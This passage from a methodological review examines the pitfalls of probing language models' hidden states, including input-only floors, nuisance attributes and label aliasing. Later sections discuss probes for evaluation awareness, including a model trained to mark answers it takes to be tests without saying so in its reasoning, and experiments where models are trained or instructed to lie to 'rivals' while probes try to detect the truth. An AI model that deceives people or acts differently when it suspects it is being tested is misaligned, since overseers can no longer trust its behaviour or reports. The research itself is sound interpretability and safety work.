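| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Also whether the square was among the last four moves, and its distance from the latest | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Also who placed a disc there, if anyone, and how long ago | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.45 |

The moves determine the board, so the ceiling is exactly 1. With the richest description, the linear probe's U is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30, so its score is not evidence that the network tracks flips.

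Yet the network does encode the effect of flips. Garg also tried the labels from Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg's *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), which mark each disc as the current player's or the opponent's. With these labels, the linear probe scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, which is 92 per cent of the headroom when calculated from unrounded scores. The hidden states came from the same network, so the negative U reflected the choice of labels and of a linear probe.

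The non-linear probe's 0.45 is also too low. Garg trained it on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues used. Li and colleagues' published accuracy of 98.3 per cent would give a U of about 0.9 against the same floor, although they tested on different games.

Nanda and colleagues also have evidence that an input-only baseline cannot explain. They changed the hidden states so that one of the opponent's discs would count as the current player's. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the network's predictions had an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the change. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the probing to seven language models and found that they learned very similar board features. This agreement does not replace an input-only baseline, since all seven models could have picked up where the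 discs were placed.

### Places on a map

Gurnee and Tegmark concluded from linear probes that the models had learned representations of space at several scales. Garg computed floors for these probes from counts of every two- to four-character sequence in a name. All scores below are R² or U.

| Places | Floor | Probe, 7-billion-parameter model | Probe, 70-billion-parameter model | U, smaller model | U, larger model |
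|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |

Spelling alone predicts a good deal about where a place is. The probes for the world and the United States did much better than spelling, but those for New York City did not. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the spelling-only score in New York runs from 0.29 to 0.37, which includes the larger model's score and lies above the smaller model's. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested, from the larger model's better result, that big enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities. A larger model might instead just make borough names and numbers easier for the probe to read. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole borough out of the probe's training, its predictions for that borough were only slightly better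 than chance.

A score well above the spelling floor does not establish that a model has a map. As Gurnee and Tegmark point out, a model might encode only which country a place is in, and the probe could then learn each country's coordinates from its training labels. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found that a rule that assigns every place its country's average coordinates has an R² of about 0.96, higher than any of the probes. Within countries, the predictions from the smaller Llama-2 model correlated at only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude.

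Leaving whole regions out of the probe's training data is a better test of whether there is a map. Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time and found that the probes tended to put its places in the right direction but not the right position, which they call weak evidence for a spatial representation. Barenholtz left out whole continents, and the probes on both language models tested did worse than a rule that always predicted the average location.

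Barenholtz also used a different floor, built from static vectors, which don't change with context. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, trained on the words around links to each article, reached 0.79. Llama-2 reached 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude on the same places. With 0.79 as the floor, U would be about 0.5.

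The article vectors test a different claim from the letter counts. They already contain knowledge from Wikipedia, and Barenholtz matched each vector to the right place, whereas a language model has to work out which place a name refers to. The vectors therefore provide little evidence about whether a name alone predicts the location. They show that associations between a place and the words used near it can produce most of the score. Barenholtz does not conclude from this that language models lack a model of the world.

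### True and false statements

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reported that a direction in the hidden states separates true statements from false ones. Garg's floor for this claim uses sequences of words and characters in each statement. It was close to chance on most of the datasets, but reached 0.97 to 0.99 on two that compare numbers. A statement that some very large number is larger than another is probably true, so a classifier can do well without comparing the two.

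The central test in the original study was whether a probe trained on one set of statements works on another. Garg put the floor through the same test, with these accuracies:

| Training statements | Test statements | Floor | Probe, 13-billion-parameter model | Probe, 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
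| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, plain only | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Wording learned from number comparisons doesn't help in judging translations, so the probes in the top two rows must have detected something else. Those results are much stronger evidence than high accuracy within one dataset. But both training sets included opposite statements, and without them the probes often failed. After training on plain statements about cities, the probe on the largest model did worse than guessing on negated statements about cities.

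The floors in the last two rows are below chance because the cues reverse. A classifier that learned to accept statements that start with a large number will be wrong every time "larger" becomes "smaller". The formula would then give a U of 0.55 to a probe that barely beats chance, so Garg does not apply it in such cases. Even successful transfer rules out only cues specific to the training topic. True statements on many topics may share other properties, such as being what an honest speaker would say.

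### Conversations that reveal the user

Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that linear probes could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat. The probes' accuracy was 0.94 to 0.98 when a prompt first asked the model about the user. Garg trained a classifier on the wording of the same conversations and got 0.92 to 0.98. For every attribute, the probe's score lay within the classifier's 95 per cent interval. A second set of probes, which Chen and colleagues used to steer the model, scored slightly below the classifier.

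Language models generated the conversations by playing users with a given attribute, and they wrote that attribute into what the user said. The user's turns alone gave a floor of 0.91 to 0.98. This leaves little room above the floor, so U is unstable. For education, a steering probe only about four points below the floor had a U of −1.17.

These results are compatible with Llama-2-Chat representing its users, since a model can learn about a user only from the conversation and would have to infer someone's age from the same cues. A better test would change the cues between training and testing. When Garg trained the wording classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 for the three attributes with suitable data. A probe whose accuracy stayed near 0.97 under the same change would be evidence of something beyond wording,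 but Garg reports no probe scores for this test.

### Two ways to lose headroom

Headroom shrinks if the floor rises or the ceiling falls. Garg demonstrates both with small transformers trained to combine the results of 32 simulated studies. Each study i reports an effect and a sampling variance σᵢ², which measures the random error in that effect. The true effects also vary between studies, with a variance τ² that the transformer isn't given. The right weight for a study is 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²), and the probe's target is the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The simple description contains only the sampling variances, so the headroom measures how much the reported effects add by giving information about τ².

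The floor rises when the target hardly depends on the hidden variable, τ². If the sampling variance σᵢ² is 0.1, raising τ² from 0 to 0.5 lowers the weight from 10 to 1.7. If σᵢ² is 10, the same change lowers the weight only from 0.100 to 0.095, so σᵢ² alone is nearly enough to predict it. The ceiling falls when the input contains too little information about the hidden variable, for example when the effects are too noisy for anyone to estimate τ² from them.

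Garg then tested the largest transformer on studies much noisier than those it had trained on. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. U went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the probe recovered about the same share of what was available, and the drop in R² doesn't show that the representation got worse.

The transformer's error on the new data rose from 3 per cent above that of an ideal estimator that knows τ² to about twice that estimator's error, so the stable U does not mean that the model performed well. Some of the increase was unavoidable because τ² had become harder to infer.

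### Adding hidden states to a baseline

Comparing a probe's score with a baseline that uses only the input can hide information that the hidden states add. For example, the states might record a word's part of speech only when it differs from the word's usual one. Such exceptions are rare, so a probe on these states would score lower than a predictor given only the word, even though the states contain the information that predictor lacks.

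*Conditional probing* avoids this problem by giving the probe both. If B is the baseline description and h the hidden state, the result is

score(B and h together) − score(B alone).

This method narrowed the measured gap between ELMo's first and second layers. Subtracting the baseline's score in the ordinary way gave the first layer 0.20 bits of information about part of speech and the second 0.16, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The second layer had lost some of what the word itself reveals about part of speech, but it had nearly as much of the remaining information as the first. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that access to word identity had distorted their comparison of the two layers.

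Garg used the same method to check the negative result for Othello. Adding the hidden states to the record of disc placement lowered a linear probe's accuracy by 0.001 when discs were labelled black or white, but raised it by 0.18 when they were labelled as the current player's or the opponent's. The hidden states therefore gave a linear probe no help with the black and white labels beyond what it could get from placement.

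However, conditional probing doesn't measure how large the gain could have been, so poorer data can look like a poorer representation. In the simulated studies, the gain from adding the hidden states fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom for linear predictors fell almost in proportion, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the share recovered stayed at 0.95.

### A weak control produces false positives

An estimate of the floor is only as reliable as the predictor behind it. Braun shows this risk with the surface classifier used as the control in tests of whether a model has already seen a benchmark. The classifier combines averaged token embeddings, character sequences, simple measures such as length and punctuation, and the probabilities that an unrelated language model assigns to the words.

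If researchers subtract the control's accuracy from the probe's and treat the excess as a sign of memorisation, adding surface features to the control may make false positives more likely. Braun tested this method on simulated data in which nothing had been memorised. It wrongly reported memorisation 3 per cent of the time with 96 features in the control, and 99 per cent of the time with 1,200. The larger control had to fit more features from the same number of examples, and its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57.

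Braun tested how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, which cancels out the control's score. Braun then subtracted the pattern found when comparing two groups of texts that the model had not seen. On real models, that correction was very uncertain. One result had a p-value of 0.0075 when Braun treated the correction as exact and 0.0745 after allowing for its uncertainty, so Braun drew no conclusion from it. Researchers who report a probe just above a floor need to allow for the floor's uncertainty in the same way.

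### Choosing the description

If a probe only matches the floor, a simple description of the input could have produced its score whether or not the claim about the model is true. The claim remains open, as the Othello network illustrates. A score above the floor counts only against the description used to set that floor, so the conclusion can depend on which description is chosen.

The description can include too much as well as too little. If Garg had added a program that applied the flips, the floor for Othello would have been 1. No higher score was possible, so even a network that tracked the board perfectly could not have passed. The description should include everything the rival explanation relies on and leave out the computation that the claim attributes to the model. The record of who placed each disc meets this standard for the claim that the network tracks flips. For the claim that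 a model represents being tested, the description would have to include the layout of the prompts.

Garg recommends stating the description before looking at the probe's score, and reporting the result for each description if several are reasonable. In the Othello case, a reader who saw only the first row of the table would credit the linear probe with a third of the headroom.

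## Attributes correlated with the target

A probe can beat a baseline that uses only the text's wording and still measure the wrong thing, because the model may also represent an attribute correlated with the target. In restaurant reviews, a probe for the reviewer's opinion of the service might partly measure their opinion of the food, and even perfect accuracy would not rule this out.

### Two scores with the same accuracy

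Klein gives a small example. Let T be 1 if the reviewer liked the service and 0 if not, and let N be the same for the food. Compare the scores

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN,

where α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.8, s₂ takes these values:

| | Disliked the food | Liked the food |
|---|---|---|
| Disliked the service | 0 | 0.8 |
| Liked the service | 1 | 1.8 |

On both scores, every review that praises the service gets at least 1 and every other review gets at most 0.8. Both scores therefore rank every positive example above every negative one, which gives an AUROC of 1. This holds for any mix of reviews, so even a test set in which the two opinions were unrelated would not show that s₂ also depends on the opinion of the food. But if someone rewrites only the sentence about the food to reverse its opinion, s₁ stays the same and s₂ changes by 0.8, nearly as much as if the opinion of the service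 had changed.

Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires. A test of anxiety may correlate with depression, because anxious people are more often depressed, but among equally anxious people, the depressed ones should not score higher. Evidence that a measure meets this requirement supports its discriminant validity, an idea Klein takes from a 1959 paper by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske. A high AUROC shows only that a score responds to the target, and s₂ responds to it as well as s₁ does.

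### Changing only the nuisance

Klein tested discriminant validity with pairs of texts that differ in the nuisance attribute but not in the target. For the restaurant reviews, people had already written the edits for an earlier dataset. For the biographies of surgeons and nurses, a language model swapped the subject's first name, pronouns and other gendered words. For Amazon product reviews, where the target was a negative opinion, the model added or removed either negation ("doesn't work" becomes "fails") or references to the writer, such as "I" and "my". Placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms to measure how much scores change after any small rewording.

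Klein trained 70 ordinary linear probes for each combination of target and nuisance on each of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The nuisance agreed with the target in 90 per cent of the training examples. The table covers only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best. It gives the average change in a probe's score when the nuisance is edited, as a share of the average score gap between the two target classes. For s₂ above, this share would be α.

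| Target | Nuisance | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

Placebo edits typically moved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06. With Qwen, 65 of the 70 profession probes were equivalent in accuracy to the best, yet gender affected some of them more than four times as much as others. Among the more accurate probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and dependence on the nuisance ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings. Editing the target did not identify the better probes either, since all the most accurate restaurant probes responded fully to a changed opinion of the service.

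The dependence matters most when the two attributes disagree. The best restaurant probe for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97 on reviews with the same correlation as its training data. On reviews that praised only the food or only the service, the most accurate probes scored between 0.44 and 0.69.

### Where the dependence comes from

First-person wording is about as common in ordinary negative Amazon reviews as in positive ones (66 and 68 per cent), while negation is much more common in negative ones (64 against 30 per cent). When Klein built the same correlation into the training data for both, the typical shift grew by 0.11 to 0.16 for first-person wording and by 0.09 to 0.11 for negation. Probes that picked up natural associations should have relied more on negation. The correlation in the probe's own training data was therefore enough to create the dependence.

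A simple model shows how. Suppose that a hidden state is

h = Tu + Nv + noise,

where u and v are directions of length 1 and c = u·v measures how much they overlap. If N agrees with T in a proportion ρ of a balanced training set, the average of N is ρ among the positive examples and 1 − ρ among the negative ones. A probe that subtracts one class's average state from the other's then has the direction

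w = u + rv, where r = 2ρ − 1.

Changing N alone moves the score by w·v = c + r. In data where T and N are unrelated, the gap between the classes is w·u = 1 + rc. The shift as a share of the gap is therefore

(c + r) / (1 + rc).

If the two directions are perpendicular and the attributes agree 90 per cent of the time, the shift is 0.8. Klein simulated hidden states of this kind and found a shift of about 0.75 for all the ordinary types of probe. If the attributes are unrelated in the training data, r is zero and the shift equals c, so balancing the data removes the dependence completely only if the directions do not overlap.

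The real models behaved similarly. After training on balanced data, the net shift for the most accurate probes was within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and product reviews. For the restaurant reviews, where the directions for food and service had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, the net shift with Qwen was still 0.02 to 0.28. Scores for individual reviews moved more than the net shifts because increases and decreases partly cancelled out. For the typical restaurant probe, a food edit changed the score by 0.25 on average, but the net shift was only 0.07.

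Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, varied the correlation between attributes such as sentiment and subject matter in artificially generated sentences. Their probes' outputs tracked the targets about equally well until the correlation reached 0.5, then less well. But a probe can evidently track its target while also depending on something else, even at lower correlations. At a 70 per cent agreement rate in Klein's data, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.4, food edits shifted the most accurate Qwen probes by 0.15 to 0.54, though the two studies used different texts and measures.

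### Edits that change too much

Interpreting any of these shifts depends on the edits having left the target unchanged. Klein had two language models judge every edit and kept only those that both accepted, which were 93 per cent of the gender edits but 41 per cent of the food edits. Human labels were available only for the restaurant reviews. By those labels, 94 per cent of the accepted edits were correct, but the models had also rejected half of the correct edits, so the ones that were kept may not be typical.

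Negation was harder to edit cleanly. Two further language models checked a sample of the accepted negation edits. One rated 12 per cent of them as wrong and the other 22 per cent, because the edit had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had garbled the text. For example, replacing "not good" with "bad" makes a review more negative, so the output of a probe that measured only sentiment should change.

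Some attributes may be impossible to edit without changing something else. In a set of online comments, the target was toxicity and the nuisance attribute was whether the comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. Replacing the group often changed what the comment claimed, as in a sentence about a baker discriminating against a gay couple. Both judges accepted only 13 per cent of these replacements in one direction and 29 per cent in the other.

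### Probes trained without the target

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a probe can do when trained on no examples of its target. For horses, for example, they first trained an ordinary probe on an image classifier's hidden states, using 50 photographs with a horse and 50 without. They then ran it on more photographs without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one. They trained a second probe to separate these 50 from other photographs without horses, and they call the direction it learns a false-positive concept vector.

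Across 148 kinds of object, the second probes detected the real target with an average accuracy of 74 per cent. The ordinary probes averaged 81 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent. Features that tend to accompany an object, or resemble it, can therefore provide 24 of the 31 percentage points by which an ordinary probe beats chance.

The two directions for each object had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of ordinary probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The cosine is weaker evidence for this than the accuracy, because the second probe's training photographs were selected using the first probe, so some similarity was expected. A cow misclassified as a horse may share real features with horses, such as four legs, and not just a field in the background.

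### Erasing the nuisance

Researchers can also try to remove the nuisance attribute from the hidden states before training the probe. Klein compared average states with and without the attribute among examples that shared the same target value, then removed the directions in which they differed. In Qwen, the effect of gender on the profession score fell from 0.22 to 0.07 of the class gap, and AUROC barely changed.

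Holding the target fixed, as this method does, is important. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) examine methods that use an ordinary probe to find the unwanted attribute, including the procedure that Elazar and colleagues applied to BERT. They prove that such a probe may use other attributes even when the unwanted one has a feature of its own that predicts the labels perfectly.

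Suppose that a hidden state has two entries, the first for gender and the second for profession, and that the training examples are

(1, 1), (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1).

The sign of the first entry always gives the gender, so a probe can classify gender from that entry alone. But common training methods favour the widest margin, which is the distance from the dividing line to the nearest example. A probe that uses only gender, with w = (1, 0), has a margin of 1. A probe with w = (1, 1)/√2 also classifies every example correctly, and its margin is √2. The widest-margin probe therefore gives profession as much weight as gender. This happens even though the two attributes are uncorrelated across the four examples, because they agree in the two examples nearest the gender-only probe's dividing line.

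Removing this direction turns the state (z₁, z₂) into

((z₁ − z₂)/2, (z₂ − z₁)/2).

A classifier that predicts profession from the second entry does not use gender before the removal. Afterwards, that entry becomes (z₂ − z₁)/2, which depends on gender as much as on profession. A second round of removal would reduce every state to zeros.

Kumar and colleagues found both kinds of damage in experiments with classifiers trained not to use the unwanted attribute. In one experiment, the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicted another, and the attribute was the presence of words such as "never". Whenever the attribute correlated with the answer in the data used for removal, removing it eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. The fall in accuracy would have wrongly suggested that the classifier had relied on negation.

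Some of the harm from removing part of speech from BERT could likewise have come from losing related information, which the comparison with random directions would not detect. Training a network until a probe can no longer find the attribute did no better. It left much of the attribute in place, and in one test it made a classifier start using an attribute it had previously ignored. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on pairs of texts that differ only in the unwanted attribute, but this method again depends on the quality of the edits.

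### Testing or exam layout

The most obvious confound for the claim that a model represents being tested is the layout of the prompts. Devbunova separated layout from being tested with four groups of prompts. Two were the usual ones, questions from standard benchmarks and ordinary requests from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. For the third, the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or word problems. The fourth used opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of everyday dialogues, as tests in a casual format.

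The standard probe was trained on only the two usual groups, while the paired probe was trained on all four. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Prompts | Correct label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Evaluation | 0.0 | 100.0 |
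| Ordinary requests | Deployment | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe evidently depended on layout. Length could not explain its success, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two usual groups. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone without changing their structure also had almost no effect. Some of the reformatted requests had accidentally included answers. Removing these raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the probe classed as evaluation from 55–70 per cent to about 95 per cent.

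Devbunova acknowledges that none of this shows that the model fails to represent being tested. The model may even have represented the reformatted requests as tests, just as a person given a question with four options would probably assume it was a test. The label "deployment" records where a request came from, and the model had no access to that information.

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the difference between evaluation and deployment. But all the evaluation prompts came from four benchmarks, and all the deployment prompts came from ShareGPT. The test prompts were a random fifth of the same collection, so a probe that recognised the sources would have done just as well. The perfect score on MuTual is suspicious because the opening line of an everyday conversation contains little to suggest a test. The probe could also have learned to recognise DeepSeek-V3's writing,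 since every prompt DeepSeek-V3 rewrote was in the deployment class.

A better test would have DeepSeek-V3 rewrite benchmark questions too, and would use benchmarks absent from training. Devbunova tested the paired probe on 920 prompts from two unfamiliar safety benchmarks, and it classified none of them as evaluation. This result would be expected if the probe had learned to recognise its sources, but the model might also have treated these harmful requests as real.

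### Later studies of evaluation awareness

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave the same four groups of prompts to open models and asked them which were tests. The best model had an AUROC of only 0.622, and several sorted the prompts mainly by format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found a similar pattern in the reasons models gave for their answers. Format and artificial-looking details made up more than 90 per cent of the reasons given by models with under five billion parameters, and about 60 per cent for those near twelve billion. These reasons may not reflect how the models reached their answers.

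Nayan and colleagues also tested probes on prompts from a benchmark of models' awareness of their own situation. The probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on reworded versions of the prompts, which the researchers take as evidence of a representation that does not depend on format. But the two classes of prompts also differ in subject matter, since one consists of artificial multiple-choice questions and the other of real users' requests. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* reports that a classifier that only counts words separates the original prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Rewording that preserves the meaning would probably leave many of these differences in place, so the word-counting classifier needs to be tested on the reworded prompts too.

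A probe's scores also depend on the wording of its training prompts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* kept the task text identical and varied only the announcement around it, using six descriptions of an evaluation and six of ordinary deployment. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and the probe's score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on which pair of announcements was used to train the probe. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variation in scores. When the study randomly swapped the evaluation and deployment labels within training pairs, the resulting directions' best-layer scores were still 70 to 116 per cent as far from chance as the published scores.

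Matched prompts can remove layout differences from a probe's training data, but the test data may still contain them. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) derived a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that announced either a real user or an AI evaluator. The direction had an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of six models. However, the test compared real conversations from WildChat with questions from an honesty benchmark, which differ in much more than whether they are tests. Within the honesty benchmark, the rank correlation between the probe's score and whether a model mentioned being evaluated stayed below 0.19 in absolute value, about what random directions gave.

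In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created a label that does not depend on where a prompt comes from. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be an evaluation, without mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers to one knowledge benchmark, but in only 0.1 per cent when the model was told that this was not an evaluation. The questions had the same layout in both cases, so layout alone does not determine the symbol.

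Ten linear probes built on the model before this training predicted the symbol poorly. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets. The direction built from the 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used scored 0.477 within WildChat, where every prompt has the same source. It scored 0.931 on a set of reasoning problems, but in that set the first word of the prompt, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

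Yet steering the hidden states along the same direction towards evaluation raised the symbol's frequency on WildChat from 14.8 to 37.5 per cent, and steering towards deployment lowered it to 0.9 per cent. The direction can therefore influence whether the model treats a prompt as a test, even though a prompt's score along it does not show whether the model has done so. The symbol is also an imperfect label. On two benchmarks where the model acts as an agent, it used the symbol in only 6.3 and 0.4 per cent of answers even when told in the instructions that it was being evaluated, so some of the probes' errors may be errors in the label.

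## Labels that agree on every training example

Klein trained probes on data in which a nuisance attribute agreed with the target 90 per cent of the time. The other 10 per cent still provided some training signal favouring the target. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, uses the term "perfect aliasing" for cases where two candidate labels agree on every example used to train a probe, so the data cannot show which one the probe measures.

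When two labels agree on every training example, researchers need examples of a different kind to find out which label a probe follows, however many they already have. If the labels were only strongly correlated, agreeing 99 per cent of the time, 2,500 examples would include about 25 on which they differ, and researchers could use those.

A model's answers are usually correct when the model judges them to be correct, but it sometimes endorses a wrong answer or rejects a right one. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right ones, using questions about either mathematics or films, and tested it on the other subject. Where correctness and the model's judgement conflicted, the direction tended to rank endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones in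 all eight tests, with an AUROC of 0.567 to 0.874. It followed the model's judgement more than the truth, which Lu could discover only because the two sometimes conflict.

### A game with allies and rivals

Jayabahu designed a game in which two labels agree on half of the trials. The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one letter, using a code that changes on every trial, such as L for 0 and K for 1.

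Each trial has four labels. With the bit and code just given, they are as follows.

| Label | Meaning | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Action | The answer that the rules prescribe | 1 | 0 |
| Token | Whether the prescribed letter comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 | 1 |
| Emitted | The model's actual answer, converted back to a bit | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

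The changing code distinguishes the token label from the others, even among ally trials. The truth and action labels are identical on those trials because the rules prescribe the true answer. Training a probe for truth on ally trials therefore uses the same hidden states and labels as training one for the prescribed answer, and it produces the same probe.

### Why the two scores add up to one

On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. Exchanging the labels turns every positive example into a negative one, which reverses each of the comparisons that AUROC counts. So for any probe trained on ally trials,

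AUROC for action = 1 − AUROC for truth.

For example, a probe might give scores of −2 and −1 to two rival trials where the bit is 1, and 1.5 and −1.5 to two where it is 0. There are four ways to pair a bit-1 trial with a bit-0 trial, and the bit-1 trial scores higher in one of them, so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The prescribed answer in each trial is the opposite of the bit, so the AUROC for action is 0.75.

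This result follows from the labels alone, whatever the model has learned. If such a truth probe scores 0.1 on rival trials, we could equally call it a probe for the prescribed answer that scores 0.9.

### Training on both kinds of trial

Jayabahu trained several models by reinforcement learning, rewarding truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals. Other models received only an instruction to deceive rivals. For each model, Jayabahu trained one linear probe for truth on ally trials and another on a mix of ally and rival trials, using the hidden state just before the answer. The table gives the final-layer probes' AUROC for truth on new rival trials.

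| Model | False answers to rivals (%) | Ally-trained probe | Mixed-trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (average of three runs) | 100 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100 | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6 | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7 | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 46.5 | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 53.5 | 0.969 | 1.000 |

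A score of 0.006 means that the probe put almost every pair of rival trials in the wrong order, and reversing its sign would raise the score to 0.994. If the hidden states contained no information about the bit, the score would be about 0.5. A probe that followed the prescribed answer would also put the pairs in the wrong order, so the low score isn't evidence that Gemma had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. In one of the three Gemma runs, the ally-trained probe ranked rival trials perfectly at some earlier layers, then fell to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and to zero by layer 29.

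The last two rows show that a probe trained on perfectly aliased labels does not have to follow the prescribed answer. Those ally-trained probes ranked rival trials mostly by the truth, although their training labels had the same ambiguity. Even Gemma's probe may not have measured the prescribed answer. Gemma almost never broke the rules, so the probe could equally have followed the answer the model was about to give.

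The comparison between the two probes is also confounded, because the mixed-trained probe had about 700 training examples, twice as many as the other, and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers. The perfect scores show that the bit was decodable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels rather than from the extra data. Jayabahu did not record how the mixed-trained probes did on new ally trials, so the results do not confirm that a single direction works for both roles. The remedy also requires labelled examples of deception, which may not be available for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

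### Decoding a bit the model was told

The prompt states the secret bit, so a probe might just decode a retained copy of it. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model has to work out the bit, for example from the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed-trained probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas a stated bit was decodable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model computed the bit. However, no model deceived rivals reliably in this version, so the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 comes only from the game where the prompt states the bit.

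Decoding the bit also doesn't show that the model believes it or uses it. When Jayabahu pushed the rewarded Gemma model's hidden states along the mixed-trained probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In a model instructed to deceive, the ally-trained direction changed the answers more than the mixed-trained direction did, even though the ally-trained direction was the worse measure of truth.

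### Refitted and frozen probes

A second problem arises when a researcher fits a new probe to each prompt, model or stage of training being compared. The scores may differ because the hidden states differ or because the fitting produced a different probe.

Jayabahu separated these possibilities by giving Llama-3.1-8B 15 different system prompts, ranging from a hint that revealing the bit to a rival might be unwise to a strict order to lie, while keeping the model's weights fixed. Probes refitted to the ally trials for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, as if some prompts had inverted the representation of truth. Jayabahu then applied a probe fitted with one reference prompt, unchanged, to the other 14, and it scored between 0.875 and 1.000.

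For one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the usual held-out test gave no reason to prefer either. How often the model lied did not explain the low score, because under another prompt it lied to rivals at almost the same rate, about 80 per cent, and the refitted probe scored 0.998.

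Freezing a probe is not always better. Jayabahu also froze mixed-trained probes from the game with a stated bit and applied them to the version where the model has to infer the bit. On the rewarded Gemma model, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A researcher who wants to claim that a representation changed needs both frozen and refitted probes, to test whether the original direction still works and whether any direction does.

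### Statements that researchers can label

Labels can also agree on every training example when probes are trained on ordinary true and false statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained small neural networks on hidden states from Meta's LLaMA 30B, using statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. At the final layer, the probe correctly classified 82.6 per cent of statements about science but only 40.8 per cent of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Adding the original science statements and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements to only 52.6 per cent.

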